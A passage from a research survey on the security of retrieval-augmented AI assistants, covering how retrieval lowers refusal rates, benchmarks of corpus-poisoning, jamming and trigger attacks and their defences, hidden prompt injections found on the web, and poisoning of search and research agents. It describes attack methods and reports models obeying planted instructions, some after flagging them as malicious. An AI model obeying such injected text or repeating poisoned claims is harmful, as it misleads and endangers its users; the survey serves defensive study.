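Some assistants decide whether to search and what to search for. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models without retrieval with assistants that searched Wikipedia or the open web. The table shows refusal rates on one of the paper's two sets of harmful requests. The safety prompt in the last column is an instruction to consider legal and ethical problems before searching and to check the answer afterwards.

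| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web | Open web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 68% | 63% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 61% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 57% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86% | 57% | 47% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90% | 62% | 72% | 82% |

Every model refused less often with retrieval. The safety prompt reversed some of this drop. It fully restored Llama's refusal rate in this test, but not consistently in the others. The margins of error are between 6 and 12 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

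With Llama, one retrieved document caused most of the drop in safety, and tripling the accuracy of the search made little further difference. Yu and colleagues infer that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. They varied the amount of text and the accuracy of the search, but not whether the text was about the subject. The later tests with irrelevant documents contradict their conclusion.

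An assistant that can choose not to search is sometimes safer than software that always retrieves. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SafeSearch* using StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 14% of them on its own, 51% when the software always retrieved documents, and 27% when the model decided whether to search. For an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rate rose from 2% to about 11% with either kind of retrieval. Training the Qwen assistant to answer factual questions more accurately raised its rate of unsafe answers from 27% to 36%, as it also searched more often, including with unsafe queries.

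The timing of the search also matters. When Nawal and colleagues had the assistant fetch the page in response to a harmless message and made the harmful request in the next one, the average score across all types of page fell from 2.66 to 2.44. They suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. However, the score was still well above the 1.80 measured without a page, and DeepSeek-V3 became more compliant.

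### Harmful texts in the store

A store that contains dangerous instructions is a more direct problem, because a good retriever will find them. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) had a model without safety training write a passage for each of 520 malicious requests, then added these passages to a store of Wikipedia text. The retriever LLM2Vec ranked the matching passage first for 61% of the requests. An older retriever, DPR, did so for only 16%, but it was worse than LLM2Vec at finding answers to harmless questions.

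Two of the six retrievers, including LLM2Vec, were built on language models with safety training, yet they found harmful passages about as readily as the others. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily change how it scores the relevance of passages to those requests.

When Llama 3 8B received ten retrieved passages, a classifier judged 67% of its answers harmful, about twice its rate with the unsafe Wikipedia passages in the first study. In this experiment, the passages had been written to answer the test requests, so the result better reflects a deliberately poisoned document store than ordinary use.

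Someone who can write a passage of dangerous information already has that information, so planting it makes most sense as a way to harm or embarrass others. For example, an attacker could plant encouragement to self-harm in the document store of a support service. A planted passage can also contain a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, which is a form of indirect prompt injection.

### What reduces unsafe answers

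Removing dangerous documents helps most when the document store contains many of them. The benchmark's accuracy figures suggest that a user is much less likely to get the specific information without the source document. With ordinary Wikipedia search, most unsafe answers came from safe documents, so removing the dangerous ones would prevent few unsafe answers.

Automatic filters also miss much of this material. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful request. When it checked each page together with the request, it flagged 86% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But it flagged only 35% when the same pages were paired with a neutral request for a summary, so its results depended mostly on the user's wording.

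Changing the form of the documents did not solve the problem either. Replacing each page with a summary left the score 0.58 points higher than without retrieval, and supplying only the most relevant chunks left it 0.88 points higher. Both methods keep the text on the subject of the request.

Filtering the answers worked better. When Llama Guard 3 checked each response, the share of harmful answers that got through was 5.1% with retrieval and 3.6% without. But the filter had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%, which would make it hard to use in a general assistant.

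Retrieved documents can also mislead the filters that check questions and answers for safety. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on the same harmful questions with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed 11% of verdicts on questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. It also changed 8% of verdicts on answers, and 64% of the changes in a hand-checked sample were for the worse. Asking the filters to reason for longer or warning them about the added context helped only slightly. An operator can avoid this problem by showing the filter only the user's question and the answer.

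Safety training with retrieval switched on had by far the largest effect. Zhan and colleagues trained a search assistant on factual questions and harmful requests, rewarding it for correct answers, safe but helpful responses, and harmless search queries. The table compares this training with two filters added to an assistant trained only for accuracy. WildTeaming consists of requests disguised to get past refusals, and TriviaQA tests ordinary factual knowledge.

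| Qwen 2.5 7B assistant | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | Unsafe, WildTeaming | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy only | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| With unsafe searches blocked | 31.1% | 84.7% | 54.6% |
| With unsafe documents removed | 35.2% | 85.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained for accuracy and safety | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |

The filters achieved little because the model could still answer from its own knowledge. Safety training changed the model's behaviour without lowering its accuracy on TriviaQA. It also reduced how often the model searched in response to harmful requests, from 69% of StrongREJECT requests to 5%.

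These results may be somewhat optimistic. The same language model supplied the safety rewards during training and judged the final answers, so the assistant may have learned which answers that model rates as safe. The harmful training requests came from WildTeaming, a collection also used for testing, although StrongREJECT was a separate test. The smaller 3-billion-parameter version improved less and still gave unsafe answers to 15% of StrongREJECT requests and 49% of WildTeaming requests. Nobody tested the trained assistants against an attacker who had studied them.

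None of these experiments included a leading model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from Nawal and colleagues, who tested six commercial or large models. Pages opposing the request raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points on the five-point scale, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.61. Better-trained models can therefore be much more resistant, though not all commercial models were. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the benchmark's questions would violate the providers' terms of service. They asked researchers with internal access to run the tests and publish the results.

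## Benchmarks that run several attacks on the same system

The experiments described so far used different document stores, retrievers, models and scoring rules, so a difference between two attacks' results may come from the set-up. A shared benchmark avoids this problem by running every attack on the same system and scoring every answer the same way. Its results still depend on its settings, because a setting that suits one attack can make another much less effective.

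### Thirteen attacks on one system

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests thirteen attacks and seven defences on a common system called RAG Security Bench. Seven of the attacks try to make the system give a particular wrong answer, using either false statements or planted commands. Three make it refuse a chosen question, and three make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. Contriever retrieved five texts per question, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and judged whether each one matched the correct answer or the attacker's. The team used 100 questions for each type of attack and averaged the results of five runs.

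The fifteen datasets consist of five existing question sets and two enlarged versions of each. The existing ones are Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). For each targeted question, the enlarged versions add either five or thirty texts that support the correct answer.

The table shows eight of the attacks on Natural Questions, first with the original store of 2.7 million texts and then with five correct texts added per question. The planted share is the proportion of the five retrieved texts that came from the attacker.

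| Attack | Aim | Success, original store | Planted share | Success, correct texts added | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | Wrong answer | 62% | 96% | 11% | 48% |
| CorruptRAG, template | Wrong answer | 89% | 86% | 14% | 7% |
| CorruptRAG, prose | Wrong answer | 88% | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| Planted command | Wrong answer | 94% | 91% | 16% | 20% |
| Jamming, command | Refusal | 85% | 75% | 3% | 6% |
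| Jamming, written by a model | Refusal | 87% | 83% | 5% | 25% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on a trigger | 99% | 100% | 5% | 9% |
| BadRAG | Refusal on a trigger | 35% | 37% | 1% | 0% |

The planted command is one of the simplest methods, yet it succeeded on 90% to 100% of questions in all five original datasets. CorruptRAG is designed to work with a single planted document, but the shares of planted documents are so high that the benchmark must have used about five per question for every attack.

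Rates for different types of attack are only roughly comparable because each type had its own questions. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions to which the system did not already give the attacker's desired response without an attack, and few questions met that condition for all three types. Without an attack, the system correctly answered 82% of the questions chosen for wrong-answer attacks and 99% of those chosen for jamming. The team therefore compares attacks only within a type.

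### Why correct documents weaken most attacks

In the original store, most questions retrieve only one text that supports the correct answer. Five planted texts can easily displace it, so the generator receives only the attacker's version. Once the store contains five more correct texts, there are about ten strong candidates for the five retrieval slots.

Retrieval explains most of the fall for CorruptRAG's template version. The share of retrieved texts that were planted dropped from 86% to 7%, or about one planted text for every three questions, so in most cases the generator never received the false claim.

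PoisonedRAG's texts still filled about half of the retrieved slots, but the attack's success rate fell to less than a fifth of what it had been. The rest of the drop must have occurred in the generator, which now received two or three correct texts alongside the false ones and usually did not give the attacker's answer.

The prose version of CorruptRAG had a slightly smaller planted share than PoisonedRAG (40% against 48%) and still succeeded on half of the questions. The difference therefore comes from the content of the planted texts. CorruptRAG claims that the correct answer is outdated, which can lead the generator to discount the correct texts beside that claim. With thirty correct texts added per question, CorruptRAG still succeeded 20% of the time on Natural Questions and 44% on MS MARCO, compared with 3% and 8% for PoisonedRAG.

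Jamming texts, which are planted to make the model refuse to answer, do badly in such competition. Those written by a language model kept a quarter of the retrieved places but blocked only 5% of answers, presumably because a model with good evidence in its prompt seldom has reason to say that it does not know.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding correct, redundant texts is a simple and effective layer of defence, but their test overstates how well it works. They knew which questions the attacker would target, and they put the exact question at the start of each added text to raise its similarity score, as PoisonedRAG does. A shop could do something similar by publishing several help pages headed with its customers' most common questions, but it could not cover every question an attacker might pick.

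The low success rates also don't measure all of the damage. With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's chosen answer on 11% of the Natural Questions items, but the system answered only 65% correctly, compared with 98% without an attack. On about a quarter of the questions, the system gave neither the attacker's answer nor the right one. These cases are mostly failures for an attacker who wants to spread one particular falsehood, but the user still loses a correct answer.

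### Settings that change the ranking

PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate is far below the 97% its designers reported on the same question set. The benchmark team used the designers' code but had GPT-4o mini write the false passages, and it often failed to produce a convincing one within the allowed number of attempts. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the success rate against the same system rose to 84%. The team estimated that a run on Natural Questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. The difference matters to researchers testing fifteen datasets, but $96 would be unlikely to deter an attacker with one target.

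The choice of similarity measure had an even larger effect on two of the trigger attacks, BadRAG and Phantom. On Natural Questions, switching from cosine similarity to the dot product, which also rewards long vectors, raised BadRAG's success rate from 35% to 81% and Phantom's from 0% to 97%. Some operators use the dot product, so Phantom can work against their systems even though it appears harmless in the main results.

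Five of the benchmark's eight authors also designed CorruptRAG, which did best on the enlarged stores. This overlap may not have skewed the results, but a repeat by another team would be stronger evidence. The tested system also lacked a reranker, the component that greatly weakened CorruptRAG in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

The team varied other parts of the system too:

- Of ten generators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted planted texts markedly better than the others, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.
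- Attacks worked less well in conversations. The software rewrote the user's last message into a complete question before searching, so the wording no longer matched the planted text.
- A design called FLARE, which searches only when the model is unsure of its first answer, resisted well because it often skipped retrieval. It would give little protection to a company whose documents contain facts the model cannot know.

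### Seven defences on the same attacks

Two of the seven defences are designed to detect suspicious texts, one by their unpredictable wording and the other by their unusually long vectors. Neither changed the success rates on Natural Questions by more than a few points. The table shows the attack success rates with the other five defences.

| Attack | No defence | Reworded question | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
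|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, prose | 88% | 83% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| Planted command | 94% | 93% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| Jamming, command | 85% | 88% | 7% | 8% | 53% | 1% |
| Jamming, written by a model | 87% | 97% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 48% | 4% | 8% | 49% | 2% |

InstructRAG changes only the prompt, adding instructions for the model to explain how the retrieved texts support its answer and to rely on its own knowledge if they are unhelpful or harmful. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and merge this with the retrieved texts. Both defenses worked far better against jamming attacks, which block answers, than against attacks that cause wrong answers. InstructRAG lowered the average success rate of the three jamming attacks from 77% to 2%, and that of the seven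 wrong-answer attacks from 78% to 50%.

The likely reason is that a planted refusal contains no competing answer. The model only has to judge the texts useless and answer from memory, which it can often do for well-known facts. A planted falsehood looks useful, so the same instruction gives the model no reason to ignore it. The protection against jamming would probably be much weaker for facts found only in a private store.

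RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved text separately, then combines the answers by their shared keywords. It did better than the two prompt-based methods against falsehoods but worse against jamming commands, probably because refusals produced by several texts can override the answer from the one text that does not produce a refusal.

Attacks had by far the lowest success rates against TrustRAG, which groups similar texts, removes the groups that look planted, and lets the model answer from the rest and its own knowledge. However, it often removed all five texts even when all were genuine. On the enlarged version of Natural Questions, the jamming command blocked 3% of answers on the undefended system and 1% with TrustRAG, but the share of correct answers fell from 97% to 76%.

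Some defences produced the failure they were supposed to prevent. Under the Phantom attack, the undefended system refused none of the questions, but it refused 30% of them when it reworded them first and 14% when it used RobustRAG. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning and with and without a defence. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, defences prevented some attacks but also introduced answers containing the attacker's target. The ranking of defences could also change depending on whether an attack counted as successful when the answer merely mentioned the target or only when the answer endorsed it.

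### Noise, contradictions, advertising and false warnings

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, tested subtler attacks on 100 questions about Chinese news from August and September 2024. People with a background in journalism did the manual editing of the attack texts. There are four tasks:

- In the noise task, the planted texts repeat one true part of the answer in many wordings, which crowds out the other parts.
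- In the conflict task, a planted text changes a detail of a genuine one, such as the probability of an interest-rate cut.
- In the advertising task, a genuine text gains a plug for a product. One example replaces a government's record of opening medical centres with its supposed support for an online health platform.
- In the answer-blocking task, a fake safety warning describes the other retrieved texts as distorted and calls for a refusal.

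The team tested fourteen components: four retrievers, two filters applied after retrieval, and eight generators. Attack texts did the most damage when inserted just before the generator. They did the least when placed in the store, because about half of the noise texts there were never retrieved. Yin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their tests of product promotion.

The table gives success rates for six of the generators, calculated from the failure rates that Liang and colleagues report. In these three tasks, one of the two texts in the prompt was an attack by default.

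| Generator | Conflict | Advertising | Answer-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 71% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 63% | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 31% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen 7B | 25% | 53% | 43% |
| Baichuan 13B | 13% | 41% | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 45% | 73% | 0% |

For the three strongest models, the fake warning did the most damage and the altered facts did the least. Advertising was more effective than altered facts against every model. A model could detect an altered fact because it contradicts another text in the prompt, but an advertisement creates no such contradiction.

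Liang and colleagues' conclusion that lighter models are safer than stronger ones holds mainly for answer-blocking. The fake warning never stopped ChatGLM 6B from answering, but that model was the most vulnerable of the eight to altered facts and advertising. The warning may fail on a small model simply because the model is bad at following instructions.

Noise has no single target, so it has no success rate. The team instead scored how well a judge model could use an answer to tell true statements about the news from false ones. This score fell as the share of noise rose.

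No component was safest against every attack. Combining two kinds of search with a reranker gave the best protection against noise but was more vulnerable to conflicting texts. A vector-based retriever was the most likely to pass on fake warnings. One filter, which removes texts that do not support an answer, hardly affected advertising or answer-blocking. The other, which summarises the retrieved texts, removed many of the advertisements and warnings. However, it also lost details that the model needed in the noise and conflict tasks, a problem that testing on advertising alone would miss.

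*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists the benchmark's small size and single language as limitations. The models it tested are also two or more years old. But the recent news stories had an advantage over Natural Questions because the models could rarely have learned the answers in training, which is closer to the situation of a company's assistant.

### No common test for all four harms

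No published benchmark appears to test false documents, hidden instructions, extraction and dangerous requests on the same pipeline and report how often each attack succeeds before and after defence. Xu and colleagues, whose survey runs to the end of April 2026, list integrity and confidentiality benchmarks separately and found no common software for testing any attack against any defence. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (October 2026) still cites SafeRAG and RAG Security Bench as the direct tests of RAG security, and neither measures leaks or dangerous requests.

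Other benchmarks also cover only some of these attacks. Qi and colleagues' benchmark covers only extraction. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded privacy from their benchmark of dangerous requests because its documents come from Wikipedia, which they assume contains nothing private. Guo and Wei's benchmark of social-media pages comes closer to a combined test because, according to Xu and colleagues, it covers both injection and poisoning. Palanisamy and colleagues call for evaluations that measure leakage, attack success, answer quality, delay and energy use together.

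The gap matters because a defence against one harm can worsen another. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it easier to block with a fake safety warning, and BadRAG's planted texts are designed to exploit that training. InstructRAG has the opposite problem because it makes the model rely on its own knowledge, which was the source of much of the unsafe content in the experiments with dangerous requests. Nobody has measured the size of either trade-off on a shared system.

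### Why the rates do not share a scale

Even a complete benchmark would not produce a single ranking, because its metrics count different things. Attack success is measured as a share of targeted questions, leakage as a share of stored or retrievable passages, and unsafe answers as a share of harmful requests. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines both leakage and poisoning rates as successful queries divided by attack queries, but a success still means a disclosed record for leakage and a wrong answer for poisoning.

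The following invented figures describe an addiction clinic's assistant over one month.

| Harm | Rate | Out of | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers about opening hours | 50% | 200 questions | 100 |
| Leaked patient letters | 2% | 5,000 letters | 100 |
| Unsafe answers about drugs | 5% | 2,000 harmful requests | 100 |

The false answers are 25 times worse than the leak by rate, but all three are equal by number of events. Most people would still consider the leak far worse than the false answers, because a wasted journey is a nuisance, while someone whose addiction is disclosed can lose their job. The clinic can also delete the planted text and correct the opening hours, but it cannot take back a leaked letter. The false answers might well rank first if they were about methadone doses instead, even though their rate would still be 50%.

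Unsafe answers are the hardest to rank by severity. Out of a hundred, ninety-nine might repeat what any search engine offers while one contributes to a death, and the person harmed may have no connection with the clinic. Somebody has to judge how bad each outcome is, because changing the formulas can't settle it. A hospital, a newspaper and a shop will judge differently.

To inform that judgement, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the fraction of the store recovered together with the number of questions it took, and refusals together with the computing resources used. They note that leakage studies do not yet use a common unit, since some count exact copies, some count personal details and others measure how well an attacker can detect whether a document is present.

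### Counting attacks and defences

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, October 2026) catalogues 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 mitigations drawn from 43 publications. Of the attacks, 16 are poisoning, 11 are data extraction, five are inference (such as membership inference), four are injection and two degrade the service. An operator can describe a system by six properties, such as whether outsiders can add documents and whether the assistant can take actions, and get a list of the risks that apply.

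The counts mostly reflect what researchers have chosen to study. Poisoning has four times as many entries as injection, but several of them may be variants that one control would stop. A single injected instruction can make an assistant forward a month of messages. Requests for dangerous information have no category. Only one of the 41 risks concerns availability alone, although jamming blocked more than 80% of answers in some of the tests above.

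The number of mitigations is also a poor measure of safety. The catalogue links 15 mitigations to data extraction and seven to indirect injection, but doesn't measure how much risk each removes. Nouyep and colleagues point out that many come from the closing sections of papers about attacks rather than from systematic trials, and that attackers have already bypassed several.

The catalogue can also mislead by omitting defences. It lists none for five risks, four of which are SafeRAG's tasks, although Liang and colleagues had already found that the summarising filter protected against two of them, advertising and fake warnings. One person extracted all the entries, and nobody has yet checked the catalogue against systems in production. An operator can use it to find attacks they had overlooked, but 40 of the 41 risks apply to a public shop search that handles images and keeps a memory of conversations,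 so the operator must still decide which to deal with first.

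## Reports from the open web and deployed assistants

Scans of the web, tests of public assistants and reports of security flaws give some idea of what text people publish or send outside the laboratory, and whether finished products repeat or obey it. This evidence is less exact than laboratory results, but some of it concerns text not written for an experiment.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

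The 12,075 hidden instructions mentioned at the start come from Khodayari and colleagues' search of Common Crawl. The November 2026 revision of their study adds examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl figure indicates how common such instructions are, because the team used the other two sources to look for more examples.

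The true number must be higher, because a search for known phrases misses instructions in other languages, in images or in new wording. It also misses instructions that a site shows only to visiting AI agents. Two researchers labelled the apparent purpose of each instruction the search found, sometimes giving one instruction several labels.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
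| Disrupting the system that reads the page | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Most disruptive instructions are demands for nonsense, such as one word repeated five million times. Khodayari and colleagues class them as offensive, but the host counts suggest that much of this disruption is self-defence. Disruptive instructions appeared on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and protective ones on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts had both. Site owners most likely want to spoil the data that scrapers collect. Promotion and theft, the purposes that would worry a user of a shopping or office assistant, account for about a tenth of the instructions.

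Of the instructions, 78% were in site owners' own content, 20% were in third-party content on hosting platforms, and only 1.4% came from user interactions. Instructions that outsiders planted in other people's pages are therefore rare in this collection, although Common Crawl contains little social media, where planting them is easiest.

Many of the instructions would never reach a generator. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends before the page. Browsers don't display them, and an assistant that receives only the page's text doesn't get them. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, which a search is less likely to return.

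### How thirteen models responded

The team then asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 different instructions from the collection. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every response. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction and how often a run failed with an error.

| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Run failed |
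|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text is the riskiest form because it removes the clues that an instruction was invisible to human readers, such as a tiny font or white letters on a white background, so the instruction looks like any other sentence. Many runs with the two longest forms failed because the pages did not fit into some models' prompts, but this explains little of the difference, since excluding the failed runs raises the rate for HTML to only about 1.4%.

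Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2%, and the medium-sized and closed models in 0.6%. The closed models, which included GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection most often, in 25% of runs. But in six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and then followed it.

In total, 81 of the 5,200 runs succeeded. These figures suggest that an assistant summarising random pages from the crawl would follow a hidden instruction about once in eight million pages. This is an estimate of the background risk, not the risk from a targeted attack. The test also ended with the summary, so it did not show whether an assistant with tools would have acted on the instruction.

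### Google's scan

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Software first looked for well-known injection phrases. Gemini then judged the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Using a language model helps remove false alarms, but Khodayari and colleagues warn that such a detector may follow the instructions it is checking.

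The two scans found a similar mixture. Google describes pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests to add context to a summary, self-promotion, and attempts to keep AI agents away, including one site that tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete the files on a user's machine, which it considered unlikely to work.

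Google judged sophistication to be low because it saw no significant use of the effective data-theft methods that security researchers had described in 2025. Most of the malicious examples appeared to come from individual site owners trying things out. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares this with a scan by the security firm Forcepoint, which also found no sophisticated campaign. However, Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even heavier reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of the instructions they found, but they point out that this doesn't prove coordination, since people may copy text they have seen elsewhere.

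Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Monthly snapshots also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, so a larger crawl could explain some of the rise if Google did not adjust for size. The increase is plausible, but one company's unpublished counts over three months are weak evidence of a trend.

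Unlike the two scans, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested finished products, giving twelve public assistants a page with a hidden instruction. One obeyed, three warned the user, and the other eight did neither. Most assistants had only one run, so a repeat could easily give a different count.

### False pages and public assistants

Such scans miss planted falsehoods, so researchers and journalists have published false pages themselves and then questioned public assistants. Thomas Germain told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his hot-dog article within 24 hours of his putting it on his website. In a similar test described on a personal website, Stoner invented a world championship in the card game 6 Nimmt! and got several leading models to name him as its winner.

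Neither false page had competition from other pages. The two stunts show that an ordinary person can publish a text and have it indexed and repeated within a day. They don't provide a success rate, and people whose attempts failed have little reason to write about them.

A marketing test was closer to a real dispute because it also included a true source. Soler's *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes an invented brand whose official list of questions and answers contradicted three false stories, on a blog, Reddit and the publishing site Medium. The tester asked the same 56 questions before and after publishing the stories. Perplexity and Grok repeated the false details as fact, and Gemini's answers changed from sceptical to accepting. ChatGPT mostly cited the official answers, while Claude found nothing about the brand. The article appears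 to be a repost and one person scored the answers, so the differences between products are only suggestive.

### The June 2026 findings

News outlets reported two larger studies of this problem in June 2026. In the first, the security company Lasso built a website about gluten-free recipes that included one dangerous claim, that colloidal silver can heal coeliac disease. Lasso ran 5,525 tests on five models, according to *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026). GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web content so that AI systems will cite it.

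The most effective method was surrounding the page with invented editorial articles repeating the claim. Llama 4 Maverick then promoted it in 92% of runs, and in 98% when the content was also laid out as a list of recommendations. GPT-4o mini reached 84% with the same combination. DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the attack, and Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it consistently.

Lasso's researchers concluded that the vulnerable models treated repetition across sites as independent confirmation, although one party controlled all the sites. This weakens the common advice to check a claim against a second source. Accounts of the test differ on the number of techniques. Underhill counts 24, while the interviewer for CloudTweaks (2026) gave 17 plus five combinations. Underhill does not report how often an ordinary search would have found the pages, so the 98% is best treated as a rate for the generator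 alone.

The second study, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), tested assistants that run many searches and write a report with sources. An attacker can't predict those searches, but they kept returning the same pages. Across 176 questions on 11 subjects, sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 subjects had at least one page from these sites that came up for more than one question.

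To avoid putting false text on the live web, the team used software that intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the short extract from one frequently retrieved page. In one example, the added sentence praised a fictitious Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report recommended it alongside real ones.

The results can be split into the two middle factors of the risk product. For an agent called Co-STORM, the chosen page came up in 60.6% of runs, and the report then named the attacker's product or business in 50.6% of those:

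0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or about 31% of all runs

The study's range of 38% to 51%, which the press often quoted, covers only runs in which the page was retrieved. The 13 planted words also made up a large part of what the agent read, since a normal extract has only about 25 words. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, in which the planted text was at most 4% of the words, the rate after retrieval was still between 30% and 53%.

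The attacks' success depended on the subject. Once retrieved, an invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in at least two-thirds of reports, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. Questions about weight-loss supplements rarely brought up a page that outsiders could edit.

The team ran the attack only on the open-source agents, with GPT-4o mini as the generator, but 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented the finding as applying to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. For the commercial products, the team could count citations but not plant content. User-posted pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Mochizuki and Noguchi found a similar gap between Google's and OpenAI's models on political questions, so an attack through Reddit would probably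 reach Gemini's users more often than OpenAI's.

The simulation also left out moderators, who might have deleted the comment. After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities reported that people were posting material to influence AI answers, and a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions adapted from related forums, and the agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. This is rare evidence of both a real attempt and its likely effect, though nobody has counted the readers who followed such advice.

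Search companies can respond by making planted pages less likely to be retrieved. *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google extended its spam policies in May 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. No published figures show how well Google enforces these policies.

The security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all in normal operation, about the login pages of large banks and shops. It found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses, as reported in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*. A reader who types a password into such a page can lose money, so this low rate may matter more than a high rate for invented restaurants. The links may come from pages aimed at AI systems or from ordinary phishing sites that the search found.

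### Audits of propaganda

States that spread false stories online may also reach people through chatbots, whether or not they intend to. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly checks whether chatbots repeat such stories. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, about 17,000 articles per claim.

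Its most informative recent audit, done with the American broadcaster NPR, is reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The two organisations took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, for a total of 180 responses.

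The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and only later added that it could find no official confirmation.

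The chatbots failed about a quarter of the time. Most users would otherwise use an ordinary search, so NPR also checked whether the first page of results from four search engines offered anything relevant that did not repeat the falsehood. By this looser standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The short AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's corrected most of the stories, while Bing's failed to correct most of them.

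Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. The first point is correct and applies to all such audits, because they measure what happens when somebody asks about a false story, not what share of all answers contain propaganda. NewsGuard replies to such criticism that some users have false assumptions and others deliberately seek support for a false claim. That justifies asking leading questions, but the resulting failure rate still isn't an average for ordinary users.

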